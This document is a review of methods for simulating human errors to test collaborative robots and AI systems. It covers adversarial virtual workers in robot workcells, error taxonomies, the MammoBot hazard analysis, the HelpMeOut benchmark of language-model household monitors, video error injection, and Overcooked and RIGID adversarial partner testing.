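Huck and colleagues used no error taxonomy and let the optimiser choose any movement. Their algorithm came from earlier work that also rewarded likely actions, but they removed that part because they wanted to find even the most improbable hazards. The virtual worker may therefore do things that no real worker would. It also had no moving arms, so the program only checked whether the robot was within reach. Each action lasted a fifth of a second and a run covered only 1.6 seconds, which is long enough for a sudden lean but much too short for someone to forget a step. In *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces*, Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021) tried adversarial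 virtual workers like this in six typical workplaces.

### Measuring distance in errors

The other 2021 study by Huck and colleagues used a taxonomy of human error. In its example, a worker fetches parts for a robot arm, which processes them and loads them onto a driverless vehicle. A normal cycle has six steps: walk to the store, pick up a part, wait for the vehicle to pass, walk back, put the part down, and wait for the vehicle to return. A worker who skips the first wait may walk into the vehicle's path.

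Huck and colleagues represented a worker's behaviour in two parts. The first is a sequence of six actions, each of which is walking, picking up, waiting or putting down. The second is three numbers that specify how the worker carries out the sequence: the walking speed and the two coordinates of the spot where they place the part. Choosing from four actions at each of six steps gives 4⁶ = 4,096 sequences. Most are impossible, since nobody can put down a part they have not picked up, and workflow rules cut the total to 266.

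They then measured each sequence's "error distance", the smallest number of basic errors needed to turn the normal sequence into that one. Following Hollnagel, they allowed four basic errors: inserting an action, omitting one, substituting one for another, and reversing two neighbouring actions. Behaviour with few errors is more likely, so the program simulated the sequences with the smallest error distance first.

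To compare the danger of different runs, Huck and colleagues scored every moment of the simulation and kept the highest score.

| Situation | Risk score |
|---|---|
| The robot is moving slower than 250 mm per second | 0 |
| The robot is faster but not touching the worker | e⁻ᵈ, where d is the distance between them |
| The robot is faster and touching the worker | 1 + the collision force divided by the permitted force |

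If d is in metres, a fast robot half a metre away scores 0.61 and one 10 cm away scores 0.90. Any contact with a fast-moving robot scores more than 1. Huck and colleagues counted a run as hazardous if it scored above 1.7, which means a collision with more than 70% of the permitted force.

The search had two phases. In the first, the program ran sequences with normal speed and placement to get an initial score for each. In the second, it took the highest-scoring sequences that were not yet hazardous and adjusted the three numbers to make those sequences riskier. It used the Nelder-Mead method, which compares the scores of several trial points and moves away from the one with the lowest risk. This method suits a simulator because it needs only scores, not derivatives. A variant picked sequences at random, with probability proportional to their scores. The baseline chose both the sequence and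 the numbers at random from the feasible range.

The table gives the average number of hazardous sequences found over ten test runs, with their average error distance in brackets.

| Search | Budget of 300 simulations | Budget of 500 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 17.2 (3.0) | 26.7 (3.1) |
| Highest risk first | 16.9 (2.6) | 34.0 (3.2) |
| In proportion to risk | 11.9 (2.7) | 23.7 (3.0) |

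With 500 simulations, the strict search found 27% more hazards than random search. The gain must have come from the optimiser, not the taxonomy. The first phase could use up to 60% of the simulations, which was enough to run all 266 sequences, so their order made no difference.

With 300 simulations, the first phase covered only the 180 sequences nearest to normal, so the order did matter. The strict search found no more hazards than random search, but the hazards it found required fewer errors. This benefit is modest, but useful to a designer who has time to fix only a few problems and wants to start with the most likely ones.

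In this study, the workflow rules defined the search space, the taxonomy ranked the sequences within it, and the optimiser set the speed and placement. HAZOP-UML and the formal operator models rely on the taxonomy much more, because it determines which errors they include.

The hazardous behaviour was also unusual, with an average error distance near three, which means that the worker typically made three errors in a six-step cycle. Applying each of the four basic errors once, on its own, and discarding the impossible results gives only 22 of the 266 sequences. A tester could try all 22 with several speeds and placements before searching further, to find out whether a single error is enough to cause an injury.

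Huck and colleagues had planted the flaws here too, so the counts measure how well the search finds dangers known to exist. They tested only this workflow in detail and did not compare the search with an exhaustive one, because of the computing time. Their simulated worker always took the expected path across the floor and didn't jump back from an approaching arm as a real person might.

### Proof first, simulation second

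A year later, Huck, Selvaraj and colleagues (2022), in *Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Automation Systems*, combined a formal model with simulation. The formal model left out timing, so it included every order in which the worker's and the robot's actions could occur. A program extracted the worker behaviours that could end in a collision. The simulator replayed these behaviours but not the robot's actions. The robot responded at its real speed, which showed whether it would stop in time.

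With 500 simulations each, this method found more hazardous sequences than tree search or random search in both workplaces tested. Tree search found more than random search in one workplace but fewer in the other, where hazards were more common. The strong results for tree search from 2020 therefore don't hold everywhere.

Huck and colleagues also counted how often the formal model and the simulation disagreed. In the simpler workplace, both found the same 22 hazardous behaviours, and the formal model missed one that simulation found. In the more complex one, both found 44, but the formal model missed another 11, a fifth of the hazards confirmed in simulation. It also raised 39 false alarms, almost half of its warnings.

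Some of the missed hazards involved a worker who bent over the workpiece and pressed the start button with an elbow, causing the robot to strike their head. Hollnagel's list classes this error as an intrusion, but the category helps only if someone thinks to include elbow presses in the tests. The tree search found the error because the simulated body had an elbow that could reach the button.

### A robot that has to touch people

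Factory tests that focus on fast contact are unsuitable for MammoBot, a two-armed robot under development at the University of York. It is being developed to hold patients with little upper-body strength in position during breast X-rays, which radiographers can't do themselves because of the radiation. Huck's risk score, for example, would be zero for a slow arm that was holding someone painfully.

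Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) returned to guide words in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*. They mapped the procedure with clinicians, robot engineers and patient representatives, then applied five guide words to its steps: omission, commission, early, late and value. "Commission" means doing something nobody asked for, and "value" means using a wrong quantity, such as too much force. They analysed human errors separately with STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis), a method for identifying actions that are unsafe in a particular context and working out why somebody would take them.

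The study separated radiographers' errors from patients' errors. Radiographers tended to act at the wrong moment, misread the system or trust the automation too much. Patients tended to move, misunderstand an instruction or fail to say that something hurt. A patient will meet the robot only about once every three years, so they don't develop the routine in which the slips that dominate Reason's account occur. Seven further patterns, such as forgetting a step or acting too early, could occur anywhere in the procedure. The errors clustered at the steps where the robot reads the patient's posture and moves its arms.

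Many of the hazards could occur with all the equipment working, such as a radiographer triggering the X-ray before the patient had settled. Stefanakos and colleagues tightened all 19 original requirements and added eight new ones. One of these requires the X-ray to stay locked until the patient's posture is stable, their arms are still, they have agreed, and the radiographer has confirmed.

A requirement like this can be a pass criterion. A tester can simulate a radiographer who presses the button two seconds early, and the system passes if no exposure follows. Stefanakos and colleagues have not yet run such tests. Their results come from a model of the procedure and expert judgement, and they plan usability studies, simulation and eventually clinical trials.

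### From the simulator to the factory floor

Simulated hazards are useful only if they resemble what happens around real robots, and there is little evidence on whether they do. *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (2016) describes the most direct check, which combined simulation and model checking of the handover with experiments on the real BERT2 robot. Agreement among the three methods would suggest that the simulated handover is realistic, but it would not show which errors workers make in a factory.

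More recently, *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Human-Robot Collaboration Using a Heuristics-based Approach* (2025) analysed recorded data from industrial human-robot work and reported that identical scenarios led to different hazards depending on what the person did. This supports varying the worker's behaviour in tests, but it does not show whether omissions and reversals are the right variations.

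Developers must also decide for themselves what counts as a failure. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a survey of robot testing that includes Huck's work, notes that safety testing often has no universal hard rules. Huck's threshold of 1.7 is one such choice. Lowering it to 1 would make every contact at speed a hazard, so the same simulations would yield at least as many hazards and probably more.

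Neither Guiochet nor Huck and colleagues compared the hazards they found with accident records. Huck and colleagues also warn that a simulation can differ from the real system, just as their formal model differed from the simulation. Factories could supply some of the missing evidence without waiting for injuries, because a protective stop often means that someone entered a moving robot's zone. If a factory recorded what the worker was doing before each stop, testers could check how many of those sequences their simulations had included.

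## How well do AI monitors catch errors injected into everyday tasks?

Unlike a factory robot, which can protect a worker by stopping, whatever the error, a household monitor has to judge whether the person has made an error and speak up in time, without interrupting people who are doing fine. AI monitors are still much worse at this than people. On HelpMeOut, Wang and colleagues' set of simulated household tasks, the best language models raised their first alarm at the right step in about half of the faulty episodes. They also raised alarms in at least 30% of the faultless ones.

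### Errors from the clinic

Neuropsychologists study everyday errors with tests such as the Multi-Level Action Test and the Naturalistic Action Test. An examiner asks a patient to do familiar tasks, like making toast and coffee, wrapping a gift or packing a lunchbox. The examiner explains beforehand what each task requires and scores errors against those requirements. HelpMeOut copies this setup, except that the monitor gets only the name of the task and must infer the requirements.

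Wang and colleagues derived nine categories of error from these tests. Each category has a rule for when the error becomes observable, because a monitor can't fairly be expected to report it sooner.

| Category | Example | When it becomes observable |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Never stirring the coffee | When the person declares the task finished |
| Sequence | Stirring before adding the last ingredient | At the step done too early |
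| Anticipation | Serving bread that still needs toasting | When the person serves it |
| Perseveration | Adding sugar, buttering the toast, then adding sugar again | At the repeated action |
| Object substitution | Using jam instead of butter | At the first use of the jam |
| Tool substitution | Stirring with a fork | At the first use of the fork |
| Action addition | Putting a pen in the lunchbox | When the pen goes in |
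| Capture | Folding a towel instead of the shirt | When the person folds the towel |
| Spatial misreach | Opening a cupboard the task never uses and taking nothing | When the person leaves the cupboard |

Like Hollnagel's phenotypes, these categories describe what an observer can see, but the same name doesn't always mean the same thing. Hollnagel uses "capture" for a run of actions from another routine, while here it means a single action on the wrong kind of object.

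### The goal-control model

Wang and colleagues used the goal-control model to choose which errors to inject. The model distinguishes two kinds of failure. If the goal for part of a task is too weak, the person omits that part. If the goal is strong enough but the person fails to suppress a competing action, they do something wrong instead.

The activation level in their generator represents the strength of each goal. For part k of a task, counting from zero, the level in the impaired profile is

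uₖ = 0.48 × (1 − 0.20)ᵏ + noise

The noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the threshold for omission is 0.30. The chances of omission in the table follow from these values.

| Part of the task | Activation without noise | Chance of omission |
|---|---|---|
| First (k = 0) | 0.48 | 4% |
| Second (k = 1) | 0.384 | 20% |
| Third (k = 2) | 0.307 | 47% |
| Fourth (k = 3) | 0.246 | 71% |

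If the person does not omit a part, they make one of the other eight errors in it with a probability of 0.12.

Wang and colleagues calibrated the generator to published results for 130 patients (54 with dementia, 46 with stroke and 30 with traumatic brain injury). Based on these results, they set omissions at 44% of all errors, sequence errors at about 12% and object substitutions at about 10%, after small adjustments to suit the simulator. In the published episodes, each category's share of errors is within 2.3 percentage points of its target, except for action additions, which make up 8.4% of errors instead of 2.8%.

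However, the formula alone would not produce this mix. In a four-part task where every error is possible, it gives an average of 1.4 omissions and 0.3 other errors, so 82% of errors would be omissions. About 60% of runs would contain more than one error, whereas only 6.8% of HelpMeOut's faulty episodes do. The generator can inject an error only where the scene allows it, and Wang and colleagues then selected episodes from a larger pool to bring each category near its target. The close match to clinical data is therefore weak evidence for the formula. The calibration also does not cover how many errors a patient makes per task, and it averages over patients with quite different conditions.

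### Wrong but physically possible

After injecting an error into a correct run of a task, the generator replays the result in a simulator. The simulator would normally reject stirring with a fork, because its rule for stirring requires a spoon. For substitutions, Wang and colleagues relax only that rule and keep the physical ones, which require the person to be in the right place and holding the fork, for example. The substitute must also be a similar kind of object, so a fork can replace a spoon but a sock cannot.

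For the other seven categories, every action has to obey all the simulator's rules. This excludes errors that make a later step impossible, such as not filling a kettle before pouring from it. A real person would lift the kettle, notice that it was empty and go back to the tap, but HelpMeOut contains no sequences like this.

The correct episodes are also tidier than real life. The simulated people vary the order of their tasks, but they finish one part before starting the next and take no redundant steps. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes some inserted errors easier to recognise from surface patterns. For example, a monitor can learn that opening an irrelevant cupboard is always an error. In a real kitchen, people often open the wrong cupboard, and few would want an alarm when they do.

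The finished set has 12,000 faulty and 8,000 correct episodes across 50 tasks, such as making a salad and filling a weekly pill box. Faulty episodes average about 25 steps.

### How the monitors did

The monitor sees the actions one at a time. After each action, it estimates the probability that an error is occurring at that step and the probability that each category of error has occurred so far. Wang and colleagues use four measures.

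| Measure | What it captures | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination (area under the ROC curve) | How often a faulty episode scores higher than a correct one | 0.5 |
| Step detection (area under the precision-recall curve) | How well the scores single out the exact step where an error becomes observable | 0.036 |
| Alarm timing | Whether the first alarm comes early, on target, late or never, and how many correct episodes set one off | 5% on target, with an alarm in every correct episode |
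| Diagnosis (F1 score) | How accurately the monitor names the category | 0.116 |

A monitor raises an alarm when it puts the probability of an error at 50% or higher. Late alarms don't count toward step detection. This is strict, because a reminder one step late could still come in time to fix the coffee.

Wang and colleagues compared human annotators and language models on 60 episodes, half of them faulty. The annotators saw the same steps and a list of the error categories. The "trained monitor" is a neural network trained on about 17,500 HelpMeOut episodes that reads the state of every object before each action.

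| Monitor | Discrimination | Step detection | First alarm on target | False alarms on correct episodes | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.967 | 0.748 | 73% | 17% | 0.778 |
| Trained monitor | 0.683 | 0.423 | 23% | 7% | 0.490 |
| Re-planner | 0.871 | 0.113 | 0% | 64% | 0.084 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.697 | 0.325 | 50% | 30% | 0.432 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.679 | 0.286 | 42% | 47% | 0.480 |
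| GPT-5.5 (low effort) | 0.631 | 0.238 | 46% | 57% | 0.489 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.572 | 0.119 | 42% | 77% | 0.519 |

There are too few episodes to rank the language models reliably. The gap between the models and people is clearer, because even the upper ends of the models' confidence intervals are below the human scores for discrimination and step detection. Newer models may do better. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort to medium cost 65% more and left its results about the same. But with reasoning switched off, several models gave scores near zero at almost every step and so rarely raised an alarm.

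The language models were surprisingly poor at detecting missed steps. Even after the person had declared the task finished, the best model scored only 0.22, compared with 0.46 for the trained monitor and 0.07 for guessing.

The re-planner distinguishes episodes with errors from correct ones well, but mostly because it checks at the very end whether the person has reached the goal. Before that point it performs about as well as the weaker monitors. Uncertainty about the goal doesn't fully explain its false alarms. When Wang and colleagues gave it the exact final state of each episode in the full test set of 500, it still raised alarms in 33% of the correct ones.

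On the same full test set, the trained monitor's first alarm was on target in 38% of the episodes with an error before the end, and it missed 52% of them. It caught 83% of spatial misreaches and 74% of sequence errors at the right step, but none of the object or tool substitutions. Its discrimination scores for these were 0.522 and 0.501, where 0.5 is chance. A monitor needs to know that coffee is stirred with a spoon to recognize stirring with a fork as an error. The same weakness could be serious in a medication task, where a substitution could mean taking the wrong pills. Language models might have this kind of knowledge, but their test had only three or four episodes per category, too few to tell.

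### What false alarms would mean at home

Most of HelpMeOut's episodes contain an error, but many people who might use such a monitor complete most tasks without making one. Suppose someone does 1,000 household tasks and makes an error in 50 of them. At its rates from the full test set, the trained monitor would raise about 19 timely alarms and 114 false ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6, at its rates from the smaller set, would raise 25 timely alarms and 285 false ones. Someone who hears ten or more false alarms per useful one will probably switch the monitor off.

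Even the human annotators would raise about 160 false alarms for every 37 timely ones. They flagged 5 of the 30 correct episodes, which suggests that some of the disagreement is about what counts as an error. A developer could require more certainty before an alarm, but the monitor would then miss more errors. The right balance depends on the task, since a false alarm about a stove does much less harm than a missed error.

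### Injecting errors into video

HelpMeOut gives the monitor a perfect written record of every action. A real monitor would have to recognise the actions through a camera, which adds errors. Loginova and Keller (2026), in *How to Correctly Make Mistakes*, used a system called PIE-V to inject errors into video. They started with 50 first-person recordings of 17 tasks, such as making a latte and fitting a bicycle wheel.

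PIE-V uses five types of error: the person can skip a step, add one, replace one with another, swap two, or do the right step wrongly, such as by spilling the milk. A planning program chooses where errors go and whether the person corrects them. A language model then rewrites the steps, another model checks that the result makes sense, and a video generator produces new clips for the changed parts. For example, if the person takes a bell pepper from the fridge instead of a cucumber, the system also changes the later washing and chopping steps to use the bell pepper.

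The planner gives each step a weight that determines how likely it is to contain an error:

weight = (0.15 + 0.85 × load) × phase multiplier

Steps that take longer or have more complicated instructions have a higher load. The phase multiplier is 0.70 in the first third of the task's accumulated load, 1.33 in the middle third and 0.98 in the last. A step with a load of 1 in the middle third therefore has a weight of 1.33, about 13 times that of a step with a load of 0 in the first third. The mix of error types also changes by phase, with skipped steps rising from 10% of errors in the first third to 20% in the middle and 25% in the last.

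Loginova and Keller justify these numbers with general accounts of attention and memory. They also set by hand how likely a person is to notice each type of error and how serious it is to change each part of an instruction, such as the object or the tool. PIE-V uses measured frequencies to choose which part to change, but these describe how often each part appears in instructions, not how often people get it wrong.

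Both generators make omissions more likely later in a task, but by different amounts. In PIE-V, a step in the last third is 3.5 times as likely to be skipped as one with the same load in the first third. In HelpMeOut's impaired profile, the fourth part of a task is about 20 times as likely to be omitted as the first. PIE-V does not model impaired people, which may explain some of the difference. Neither figure comes from counting omissions at each point in a task.

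PIE-V injected 102 mistakes and 27 corrections into the 50 recordings. A separate count lists 141 "mistake steps" for the same set, and Loginova and Keller do not explain the difference. The corrections are a useful addition because the people in HelpMeOut never set out to repair an error. But the ratio of about one correction to four mistakes follows from the hand-set chances of noticing a mistake, so it is not evidence about how often real people recover.

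### Injected, staged and natural errors

Existing video collections get their errors in other ways. For CaptainCook4D, which has 384 cooking videos, participants deliberately departed from the recipes. The errors in EgoOops, a collection of 50 videos of tasks such as wiring a circuit, were scripted, but small unscripted deviations such as extra grasping still appeared in the supposedly correct runs.

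Natural errors are closer to what a monitor would face, but the kinds of errors people make depend heavily on the task. Epic-Tent filmed people putting up a tent outdoors and also recorded how uncertain they felt, which could help explain their errors. People assembling toy vehicles in Assembly101 rarely leave out a part because they keep going until the toy is complete. A test based only on Assembly101 would therefore include few omissions, the most common error in the clinical data.

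Loginova and Keller asked five people to rate PIE-V's errors and errors that GPT-5.2 wrote without PIE-V's planner. The same people also rated the errors in 25 videos from each of four collections, including EgoPER, which covers five simple recipes.

| Source of the errors | Judged to be genuine mistakes | Plausibility (1–5) | Difficulty of noticing (1–5) | Judged to break the logic of the procedure |
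|---|---|---|---|---|
| EgoPER | 51% | 2.67 | 1.88 | 26% |
| EgoOops | 72% | 3.73 | 1.63 | 28% |
| Assembly101 | 65% | 3.69 | 2.09 | 12% |
| CaptainCook4D | 74% | 3.71 | 2.32 | 12% |
| GPT-5.2 without the planner | 55% | 3.08 | 1.76 | 25% |
| PIE-V with GPT-5.2 | 89% | 3.41 | 1.76 | 6% |

PIE-V did best at producing errors that matter while keeping the procedure coherent. Loginova and Keller also say it shows stronger signs of plausibility than existing collections, but it was rated more plausible only than EgoPER. The other three collections scored higher than PIE-V. PIE-V's errors were also fairly easy to notice, so a monitor that catches them might still miss subtler ones.

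The raters considered almost half of EgoPER's labelled errors to be acceptable variations. This affects every result on EgoPER, because a monitor scores lower when it ignores a harmless variation.

Errors are also far too frequent in these collections. In the rated samples, 52% of steps in CaptainCook4D and 37% in EgoPER were mistakes, compared with about 11% in PIE-V. A monitor trained on videos with so many mistakes may overestimate how often errors occur.

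### Recent results on video

Progress on EgoPER has been quick. Ozsoy, Doorenbos and colleagues (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of VLMs for Zero-shot Procedural Mistake Detection*, gave the recipe and the whole video to a general video-language model untrained on the task. The model correctly classified 84.1% of EgoPER segments as faulty or not, compared with 79.7% for the best specially trained system. On a stricter F1 score, which also requires locating the segment, it reached 41.0% on EgoPER but only 17.9% on CaptainCook4D.

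Some of the model's apparent failures came from debatable labels. In one oatmeal video, the person poured water into a cup and then into the bowl. This was labeled as two errors, but the model treated it as one correct pour, as many people would.

A monitor that watches the whole video first can't help while the task is still going on. Feldman, Shimshoni and Dror (2026), in *Online Mistake Detection in Instruction-Conditioned Procedural Video*, trained a model to judge each action soon after it ended. The model reached an F1 score of 84.1% on EgoPER, compared with 8.9% before training. (This score averages over faulty and correct segments, so it is not comparable with the 41.0% that Ozsoy and colleagues report.) The untrained model still classified 88.7% of segments correctly, but a monitor that never raised an alarm would have been right about 89% of the time, because 621 of the 694 test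 segments were correct.

Training on examples of errors therefore seems to help a lot, which is a good argument for generating more of them. But Feldman and colleagues trained and tested their model on the same five recipes, and it was much weaker on slips, with an F1 score of 56.4%. In EgoPER, a slip is an attempt that fails to achieve the aim of the step, such as pouring water into the wrong bowl.

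A test with more varied tasks gave much worse results. *EgoErrorVQA* (Li, Li et al., 2026) tested models on short clips from CaptainCook4D, EgoOops, Epic-Tent and Assembly101, asking whether a particular step contained an error and of what type. The highest precision any model reached was 17.5%, compared with 82.6% for people. Qwen2.5-VL-7B flagged about 97% of the errors but also around 95% of the correct steps. EgoGPT accepted 94% of the correct steps but detected almost none of the errors. The study mostly tested small or older models, including GPT-4o, so these scores are a poor guide to the best current systems.

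### What real recordings would add

Two experts, one in neuropsychology and one in nursing care, jointly reviewed 24 HelpMeOut episodes without seeing the labels. They judged 10 of the 12 injected errors plausible and agreed with the generator's category for 8 of them. The result is encouraging, but with only 12 errors, the true share of plausible ones could be anywhere from about 52% to 98%.

Even a much larger review could show only that people might make these errors, not how often they do. Experts who see only the generator's output also can't point out what is missing from it. Plausibility is hard to agree on, too. Loginova and Keller's raters had an agreement score of 0.49 on the plausibility of PIE-V's errors, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They also saw the errors highlighted in advance, so their ratings of how easy each one was to miss are partly guesses.

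Recordings of real users would supply the missing error frequencies, including whether people forget late steps 3 times or 20 times as often as early ones. They would also capture the hesitation, glances and fumbling that often come before an error. HelpMeOut leaves out these signs, which might allow a monitor to help sooner. Recordings made with the monitor switched on would also show what people do after a spoken alarm. Someone with dementia might correct the error, ignore the alarm, or become confused and abandon the coffee.

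Such recordings are hard to get because they involve filming vulnerable people at home, and some of these people may lose the capacity to consent. It would be easier to start by filming consenting patients as they take the Naturalistic Action Test, since examiners already score the errors in it. Researchers could then count the errors that fit none of the nine categories, and test whether a monitor trained on HelpMeOut catches the other errors as often as it catches simulated ones.

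## How do taxonomies compare with learned and adversarial partners?

A household monitor only watches and speaks, but many collaborative AI systems act at the same time as the person. Researchers often study this with Overcooked, a video game where two players cook together. In a common research version, the players put three onions in a pot, let the soup cook, scoop it into a dish and serve it for 20 points. The kitchens are cramped, so the players have to divide the work and avoid blocking each other.

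Researchers in this field rarely use error taxonomies. Instead, they write edge cases by hand, train models on recordings of human play, build populations of artificial players, or train adversaries to make the agent fail. Each method produces some deviations and leaves out others.

### Edge cases written by hand

Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, borrowed the unit test from software engineering, where a programmer writes down an unusual input and the output the program should give. They brainstormed situations that a good player should cope with, such as a partner who stops playing for a while. They turned these into concrete positions where the right move would be obvious to a person, and dropped the few situations where it wasn't. Then they watched trained agents play, and played with them in odd ways, to find more edge cases.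 Each test had several starting positions, because a trained agent's behaviour can change with irrelevant details such as where a plate is.

The suite had ten kinds of test in three categories.

| Category | Example | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| State robustness (5 kinds) | There is a cooked soup on the counter | Pick it up and deliver it |
| Agent robustness (3 kinds) | The agent is blocking its partner's path | Move out of the way |
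| Agent robustness with memory (2 kinds) | The partner stands still | Take over the partner's work |

The right response in the first category is the same whoever the partner is, but in the last category the agent can recognise the problem only by remembering what its partner has been doing.

The deviations that appeared depended on what the authors imagined or noticed. A tester working through Hollnagel's phenotypes would probably have added a partner who repeats a step, for example by bringing onions to a full pot. But the taxonomy would not have led the tester to include the blocked path, where the agent is at fault rather than the partner.

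Knott and colleagues ran the suite on agents trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by the score. The agents had trained with one simulated human or a population of them. Some simulated humans imitated recorded players, and others used a hand-designed planner with adjustable human weaknesses, such as pausing to think. Some agents also started their training games from positions in recorded human games.

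None of the trained agents scored above 65%. To check that the tests were fair, Knott and colleagues also ran the planner with its abilities set to the maximum. It scored 86%, 95% and 75% in the three categories.

The average score in ordinary games did not reveal these failures. Starting from positions in human games improved the test results but left the average score unchanged or made it worse. An average weights each situation by how often it arises, so an agent that gets stuck whenever a stray dish is on the counter loses little if stray dishes are rare.

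The simulated humans show most clearly that players with similar average scores can differ greatly on robustness tests. The planners, which were fitted to human play, averaged 77.7 points with a set of test partners, 8% more than the 71.8 averaged by the copies of recorded players. On the state robustness tests, the planners scored 81%, about four times the copies' 21%.

These agents date from 2021, and each was trained for a single kitchen. Most later coordination studies have gone back to comparing scores. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), which trained agents with deliberately suboptimal partners, also counted collisions per delivery in games with real people. Collisions show poor coordination more directly than scores do, but counting them would not reveal an agent that ignores a finished soup.

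### Copies of recorded players

The copies came from behaviour cloning, which trains a network to predict what a recorded player did next in each situation, so the deviations that appear depend on the recordings. Knott and colleagues had about 30 games for each kitchen, after removing low-scoring games in which a player seemed disengaged. This filtering is sensible for training data, but it also removes the partner who wanders off, a deviation their test suite includes.

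Cloned players also behave unpredictably once a game leaves the recorded situations. They scored only 21% on the state tests, where the right move is supposed to be obvious to any person. Researchers still use such clones as "human proxies" to evaluate new agents. A high score with a proxy is therefore weak evidence that an agent can handle unusual human behaviour.

### Populations of artificial players

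An agent that trains only with copies of itself develops habits that fail with other partners. Population methods train it with many different partners. Fictitious Co-Play (FCP) includes versions of each partner saved early, midway and late in training, so that some are unskilled. Another method, CoMeDi, searches for partners that play well with partners like themselves and badly with others.

In a population of learned partners, the deviations depend on random starting conditions, the stage of training and the chosen measure of diversity. An early version plays badly because it has not learned the task, whereas a person who makes a slip knows the task well. Such a population may therefore include something like a novice, but probably not an experienced cook who gets distracted.

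*PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to describe different styles of play, such as a partner who concentrates on taking onions to the pot, and to write a program for each. It then tested agents on scripted partners that people specified in advance. The table shows each agent's average reward in Overcooked with the scripted partner it did worst with.

| Training partners | Worst-case reward |
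|---|---|
| Copies of itself | 0.0 |
| FCP | 0.0 |
| Maximum-entropy population, which rewards varied behaviour | 2.3 |
| CoMeDi | 11.2 |
| PopGen | 31.2 |

PopGen did best, but its standard deviation across five training runs was 44.6, larger than its average. Its partners are easier to understand than most because each has a written description. The descriptions cover styles of play rather than errors, but a tester could apply the same process to a taxonomy with entries such as "scoops the soup and then forgets to serve it".

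Collaborative AI has to cope with changes in its environment as well as in its partners. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied both the kitchens and the partners during training. Agents trained in only one kitchen failed when moved to 100 new ones. In games with 73 people, the agent trained with both kinds of variety scored higher than five other agents, even though the kitchens were new to it. A suite of human errors run in only one kitchen could therefore miss failures that appear when the layout changes.

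People also change their approach partway through a task. In *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) swapped the partner for a different one halfway through a game. A version of their agent that didn't update its initial judgment of the partner scored much lower in the second half. The full agent adapted, and it also did best with human players. But preparing an agent for unusual partners can make it worse at routine work. With artificial partners in a kitchen where each player has a fixed role, the full agent scored 28 points, while a simpler agent scored 70.

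### Adversaries and the problem of sabotage

An adversary learns which partner behaviour makes a particular agent fail, so the deviations it produces depend on that agent's weaknesses. In a cooperative task, however, an adversary can make success impossible for any agent. Knott and colleagues pointed out that an adversary in Overcooked can simply stand at the serving counter so that nobody scores. Testers learn nothing about the agent from such a failure.

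Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, restricted the adversary to partners that a model of cooperative play could produce. Even then, an adversary that only wanted a low score chose partners such as one who stood still in a corner. They got better results when it maximised regret instead:

regret = partner's score with a copy of itself − partner's score with the agent

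The adversary gains nothing by choosing a partner that stands in a corner, because that partner scores nothing when paired with a copy of itself. In a study with 40 people, the agent trained this way scored 38% higher than the previous best method in a kitchen with two recipes, but there was no significant difference in a simpler kitchen.

Regret is a good way to avoid useless training partners, but it is too strict for testing, because real people stand still when the phone rings. Knott and colleagues included that deviation in their test suite.

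Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, required the adversary to play as well as possible with at least one other partner. One victim earned 240 points with a copy of itself and only 4.6 with the adversary. The victim assumed that both players would walk around the kitchen clockwise, and the adversary walked the other way. Walking the other way is a serious deviation, but it isn't an error, and no list of human errors would have suggested it. But the adversary will not make many slips, because it always trains to maximise its score with at least one partner.

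Another option is to fix the set of partners and let the adversary decide only how often each appears. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) showed that an agent with the best possible score against the worst mixture will do at least that well against any other mixture of the same partners. Testers could adapt this by treating each error in a taxonomy as a partner and reporting the worst result as well as the average. The guarantee does not cover deviations outside the set.

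### RIGID: making unnatural behaviour costly

In 2023, He, Erickson and colleagues, in *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier*, let the adversary move however it liked but penalised it for moving unlike a person. Their method, RIGID, trains a simulated person to maximise

−R − λD

R is the reward that the simulated person and the robot earn together. D measures how far the simulated person's movements differ from a reference set, and λ sets the size of the penalty for that difference. If λ is zero, the simulated person is trained only to make the robot fail. If λ is very large, it moves almost exactly as in the reference set. To estimate D, a second network called a discriminator learns to tell the simulated person's movements from the reference ones.

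He et al. tried this on a simulated robot arm that scratches an itch for a seated person. The itch is on the forearm or upper arm, and only the person knows which. The robot loses reward if it touches the person anywhere else. It succeeded almost every time with the simulated person it had trained with.

RIGID trained 54 adversaries with different values of λ and plotted each one by its naturalness (how often the discriminator mistakes its movements for reference ones) and by how badly the robot does. The outermost points form the "natural-adversarial frontier", and a smaller area under it indicates a more robust robot. The most useful points are in the middle, where the adversary moves fairly naturally and the robot still fails.

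He and his colleagues then compared the frontier with failures that people found in virtual reality. Eight novices used the robot normally, and one of the researchers deliberately tried to make it fail. For both robots tested, all the behaviour of the novices and the researcher fell inside the frontier, which means RIGID had found behaviour that was at least as natural and more harmful. Fifteen other novices judged RIGID's movements about as natural as users' movements with the same naturalness score.

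This is good evidence that RIGID can find failures that people miss, although the comparison was uneven, with 54 trained adversaries against one expert. The expert, however, gave the simplest explanation of a failure, which was that extending an arm sent one of the robots into an unstable spin.

He and colleagues also used the frontier to compare ways of training the robot.

| Training | Area under the frontier | Success with the usual simulated person |
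|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.630 | 100% |
| Several simulated people | 0.584 | 83% |
| Learned representation of varied people | 0.668 | 95% |
| Standard, then retrained on RIGID's failures | 0.473 | 100% |

The paper describes both existing robust methods as improvements on standard training, but its figures show a larger area for the second method than for standard training. The retrained robot did best, though it had an advantage because RIGID supplied both its training cases and its final score.

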